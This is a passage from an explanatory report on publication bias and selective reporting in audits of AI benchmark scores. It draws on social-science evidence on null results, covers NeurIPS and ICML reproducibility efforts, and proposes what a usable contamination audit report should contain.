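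But the corrected score looks more certain than it is. Suppose the buyer needs a model that solves at least 70% of tasks. The corrected score of 73% passes, but all three prediction formulas, applied to the example audits, give roughly a one in three chance that inflation exceeds 10 points, which would put the model below 70%.

A flat discount also doesn't help compare two models, because subtracting 7 points from both leaves their order and the gap between them unchanged. It penalises developers who kept their data clean and gives the others no reason to improve. A discount based on known features of each test is fairer. Gencay, for example, sets a higher standard for a trading strategy when more strategies have been tried, although this corrects only for luck.

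A claim that one model beats another, or that a system has reached some level of ability, should remain unproven until an audit is precise enough to test it. A buyer who has to decide on a system now can reasonably discount its reported score, but should try a range of discounts and check whether the decision changes. If it does, an audit of that system is probably worth paying for.

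## How null results are published, cited and reported

Readers see only published audits, so if auditors publish findings of inflation more readily than null results, inflation will look more common than it is. Researchers call this publication bias, or the file-drawer problem. The best evidence on it comes from fields outside AI where researchers have counted the unpublished studies.

### Studies that nobody writes up

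In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. The archive includes the studies that never led to a paper. Reviewers approve every proposal in advance and TESS requires adequate statistical power, so a null result usually isn't due to a poor design or a small sample.

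The team started with 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers reporting the results, emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none, and were able to classify 221 of the experiments.

| Result, as the researchers described it | Share of studies | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all hypotheses supported | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% |
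| Most or all hypotheses not supported | 22% | 20% |

Researchers wrote up 35% of the null results, compared with about 95% of the strong ones. Among the studies they wrote up, the strength of the result was not significantly related to publication. Dividing the share published by the share written up gives a publication rate of about 57% for written-up null results (20 ÷ 35) and 63% for strong ones (60 ÷ 95).

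This doesn't rule out editorial bias against null results, because researchers may have written up only their most interesting ones. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication and nine had moved on to other work. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

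Franco and colleagues relied on researchers' own accounts of their results, and they studied only survey experiments, which are one kind of social science. They argue that the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because anyone who has won a competitive grant to collect data has good reason to publish.

### How researchers rate and cite null results

The fear of rejection seems realistic. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland, Roth and Stegmann gave about 480 economists short descriptions of studies. They randomly varied whether a study reported a large, significant effect or a null result, and kept the sample size and precision the same. The economists thought the null versions were about 14 percentage points less likely to be published. They also rated them as less important and less precisely estimated.

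These were opinions about hypothetical papers, and real editors might behave differently. The penalty was larger when the description gave a p-value than when it gave a standard error, so an auditor with a null result has another reason to report an interval.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect their data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

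Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, or for repeating a study they suspect is wrong. Even so, a 96% success rate is hard to believe for ordinary research, because researchers would have to be right almost every time and have samples large enough to show it.

Published null results also attract fewer citations. In *Scientific citations favor positive results*, Duyx and colleagues (2017) combined earlier studies of citation counts and found that articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as articles without them. The ratio was 2.7 for articles in which the researchers explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was right. Significant results may tend to appear in better-known journals, which would account for part of the difference. A reader who finds audits by following citations will tend to reach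 those with positive results first.

### Negative results in machine learning

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow and related problems. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, such as an inefficient version of the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers left out unfavourable outcomes and rarely published negative results. With a fair baseline, many of the claimed successes might have become findings of no advantage, which are seldom published.

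Corrections are harder to make in machine learning because researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which generally have no permanent editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this leaves critics with poor choices. One researcher found that a much-discussed new training method had beaten a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it. Another critic published a reply to a well-known paper in the online journal *Distill*, which has received 2% as many citations as the original.

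Comments on famous papers would get fewer citations than the papers themselves in any field, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of neglect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because systematic evidence is scarce.

One proposal is for the large conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct and rigorous, whether it addressed a central claim, how influential the criticised work was, and whether the critique helped later research. The original researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticised. The track would also accept critiques of reproducible results that rest on an unrealistic assumption. This would suit contamination audits, since inflated scores are often reproducible.

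The main objections to a special conference track for refutations are that conferences already publish the important ones, that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can be wrong. As an example of the last, Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that claimed a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues reply to the first objection that reviewers are often indifferent to critiques of work they don't care about, and that some have ties to the work being criticised. They don't count rejected critiques, so the size of this problem is unknown.

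### What came of the proposal

The proposal appeared in the position-paper track of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which also held a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, on the proposal and two related papers. By December 2026, NeurIPS had not created the track as proposed, but it had opened two routes that serve much of the same purpose.

One is a reproducibility track that grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published results, so the 2025 proposal may have had little to do with the track. The organisers say in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. They also admit that such studies fall short of the field's usual standard of novelty.

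The track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first be accepted by the journal TMLR and do not become part of the conference proceedings. They must also concern papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025. That seems to exclude audits of scores that companies published only in launch announcements, as they often do.

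MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which critiques a method for generating text, won one of the awards. The first three people named on the 2025 proposal wrote it, and it appears to be the same critique they had offered as a model submission. None of the 16 titles mentions contamination or temporal leakage.

The other route is probably better for benchmark audits. For 2026, NeurIPS widened its datasets and benchmarks track and renamed it "Evaluations & Datasets". In its call for papers, NeurIPS asks for reproductions, audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results. Submissions do not need a new model or a better score, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings.

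Two smaller workshops for negative results, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, had already begun in 2020, and TMLR gives a special certification to reproducibility studies. Auditors therefore have less excuse than before to blame a lack of places to publish. But a new track helps only if auditors write up their null results, and the TESS researchers gave up on most of theirs before submitting them anywhere.

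An event linked to another large conference, ICML, reduced the work of writing up results. For 19 days in summer 2026, volunteers used AI coding agents to test claims from the conference's papers. In *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), ICML 2026 Agent Repro asked them to publish logbooks of their experiments, including failures and shortcuts. The organisers also offered $500 for the best falsification or negative result.

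A summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers (about 11%). Many tests were smaller than the originals or lacked the original code or data, so a failure in a logbook is a reason to re-examine the paper but doesn't refute it. Still, the project produced a public record of thousands of attempts, many of which would probably never have become papers.

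### How selective publication changes the picture

Suppose researchers carry out 20 audits and five of them (25%) find inflation. If all five are published but only a third of the 15 null results are, readers see five of each and conclude that half of all audits find inflation.

| What reaches readers | Audits that found inflation | Null audits | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | 15 | 25% |
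| All positive audits, a third of the null ones | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| One in five positive audits, all the null ones | 1 | 15 | 6% |

The second row shows the result if positive audits are three times as likely to be published as null ones, which is roughly the ratio in the TESS studies (60% against 20%). A reader who knew the ratio could correct for this by counting each published null audit three times, which gives 5 out of 20 again, but nobody knows the ratio for AI audits.

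Selective publication also makes inflation look larger than it is. In the earlier example with 200 items on each side, an estimate had to reach 9.6 points to be significant. If the true inflation is 5 points and only significant findings of inflation are published, the published estimates will average about 12 points. A buyer who subtracted that average from other scores would take off more than twice the right amount.

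The third row of the table shows the opposite pressure. An outside researcher may find a clean audit dull, but a developer can use it in marketing and has a reason to keep a damaging one private. With four of the five damaging audits withheld, only 6% of the published audits show inflation.

If a developer commissions only one audit, its power to suppress the result doesn't change what a clean report means, because it would have published a clean report anyway. A clean report is weaker evidence if the developer commissions several audits and publishes the best. If audits flag 60% of inflated scores and 10% of sound ones, as in the earlier example, a clean report from the only audit lowers a 30% chance of inflation to 16%. If the developer commissioned three independent audits and would publish any clean one, an inflated score has a 78% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.6³),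 and seeing a clean report lowers the chance of inflation only to 25%.

Tests in which a trading agent shows no advantage may go unpublished. The agent's developer gains nothing by publishing them, and an outside researcher may think the result too unsurprising to write up. The published record is therefore likely to be too favourable to the agents.

### Evidence from AI audits

There appears to be no study of AI audits comparable to the one on TESS. Such a study would need a list of audits compiled before anyone knew the results, and auditors have no shared register. The available evidence comes from individual cases and from selective reporting in neighbouring areas.

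The clearest case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like, and that one company tested 27 versions. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. The versions probably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would have been real. Companies that choose which scores to reveal could also choose which audits to reveal, though this is not evidence that they have.

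Some developers have published findings that reflect badly on their own models. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported signs of memorisation in its own GPT-5.2 as well as in competitors' models. But the finding affected every leading developer, so it did OpenAI less harm than an admission that only its own score was inflated.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes two partial disclosures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests. Both companies still used the scores to promote their models. A footnote like Anthropic's doesn't show whether the company ran other checks and left them out.

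Most developers publish no adequate figures on the overlap between their training and test data, which could mean that they found a lot of overlap, found none, or never looked.

Outside researchers sometimes publish null results. Zeng and colleagues published a negative study of bitcoin futures, and Zhang and Stadie reported a series of tests that found no significant leakage. We can't tell from these papers how often null results are published, because we don't know how many similar studies nobody wrote up.

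### Preregistration, registered reports and complete logs

Preregistration makes it harder to omit an unwelcome outcome or present a chance finding as a prediction. Henry Zhang, for example, reported all three failed hypotheses in the survey of trading papers.

Of the three failed hypotheses, the data contradicted only the prediction about how few papers would count their strategies. The other two linked high reported Sharpe ratios to short tests and to missing trading costs. The data could neither support nor refute them, because only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and just two of those left out costs. Anyone who reports a failed hypothesis should therefore say whether the test had a fair chance of confirming it.

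The survey also has a public log of corrections. Zhang's first analysis script chose papers by the wrong criterion, which guaranteed that 100% of them would appear to lack a control for leakage. The corrected script followed the original plan and gave 98%. The difference is trivial, but without a fixed plan readers could not have told whether the change was a correction or a convenient choice.

Preregistration does not oblige auditors to publish, so an auditor could register ten audits and report only three. Readers can count the missing seven if the register is public, but not if the plans are stored only on the auditor's own computer. Each entry has to name the model and the score under audit, or the auditor could later attach the plan to whichever model produced the most striking result.

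Registered reports address publication bias more directly, because the journal accepts the paper before the results are known. They also let reviewers reject an audit that is too small to be informative. Franco and colleagues warn that two-stage review can't help publish null results that researchers never submit, but this is less of a problem when the journal has already accepted the paper and the researchers only need to finish it.

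Reviewers may take so long to approve an AI audit plan that the developer has already replaced the model. A journal could avoid this by approving a protocol once and letting auditors apply it to each new model, on condition that they publish every result. The TMLR route into NeurIPS doesn't work this way, because TMLR has to accept the finished paper.

Complete logs of attempts help readers account for selection within a study. Zhang recommends research software that records every trial automatically, so that the count does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Zeng and colleagues kept every trading rule that their search methods proposed, including invalid and duplicate ones, so readers can count the failed attempts too. But a log misses anything tried outside the logging system, so a researcher can still test ideas elsewhere and log only the successful one.

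Funders could also penalise researchers who don't write up funded studies, as Franco and colleagues suggest. An organisation that pays for AI audits could make publication a condition of the contract, which would stop both the auditor and the developer from withholding the result.

### What a usable audit report contains

Zhang proposes that every paper on trading with language models should include six lines of information:

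1. the dates of the test period and the number of assets;
2. the main model, its training cutoff and whether the test comes after it;
3. the trading costs, and the cost at which the profit would disappear;
4. the number of strategies, prompts or configurations the researchers searched before the one they report;
5. a result corrected for that number, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio;
6. a comparison with a benchmark, or with what chance would produce from a similar mix of trades.

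Few current papers would satisfy this list. In Zhang's survey, only five of the 75 trading tests included all three of trading costs, a control for leakage and a count of trials. Most of the list also applies outside trading. For a coding benchmark, the first line would give the dates and number of the tasks, and the fourth would cover prompts, scaffolds and repeated runs. Only the line on trading costs has no close equivalent.

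Ganhotra asks for something similar from the people who run coding leaderboards, under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what the hidden tests require that the model isn't told, what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also show a score for that part. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how the company had checked it.

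Results for individual tasks are important because they let outsiders check an audit's conclusions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without labels showing which tasks were faulty. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks or check whether they agree with the labels. If auditors publish detailed explanations of hidden tests, those explanations could end up in training data. Auditors can reduce that risk by releasing only task identifiers and a short fault code for each.

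Both proposals mainly cover how to report a score. An audit report also needs to state the smallest inflation the audit could reliably detect and any interests that might have influenced the auditor. The table shows a short example report for an invented audit of a coding model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A, at default settings, leads its nearest rival by 6 points |
| Dates | Training cutoff 31 January (stated by the developer); release 1 May |
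| Test items | 200 tasks from before the cutoff and 200 from after the release; results for each task published |
| Access | No internet; later project history deleted |
| Check on the audit | Log review caught 18 of 20 planted leaks |
| Control | Model C, whose training ended before the oldest task |
| Plan | Registered publicly on 1 August; one change, made before scoring |
| Attempts | Three runs, all reported; no other audits of this score |
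| Inflation | 4 points (95% interval −6 to 14) |
| Smallest detectable inflation | 14 points, with 80% power |
| Interests | The auditor sells a competing benchmark; the developer paid nothing and could not block publication |
| Conclusion | The audit can't settle whether inflation explains the 6-point lead |

Without the line stating how much inflation the audit could detect, a reader could easily take the audit as support for the developer. The auditor could have calculated that figure beforehand and then either collected more tasks or tested a less demanding claim.

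The disclosure of interests should include non-financial ones. An auditor may have built a rival system, depend on the developer for access to the model, or hope to work there. Readers also need to know who could have stopped publication and how many other audits of the same score the developer commissioned.
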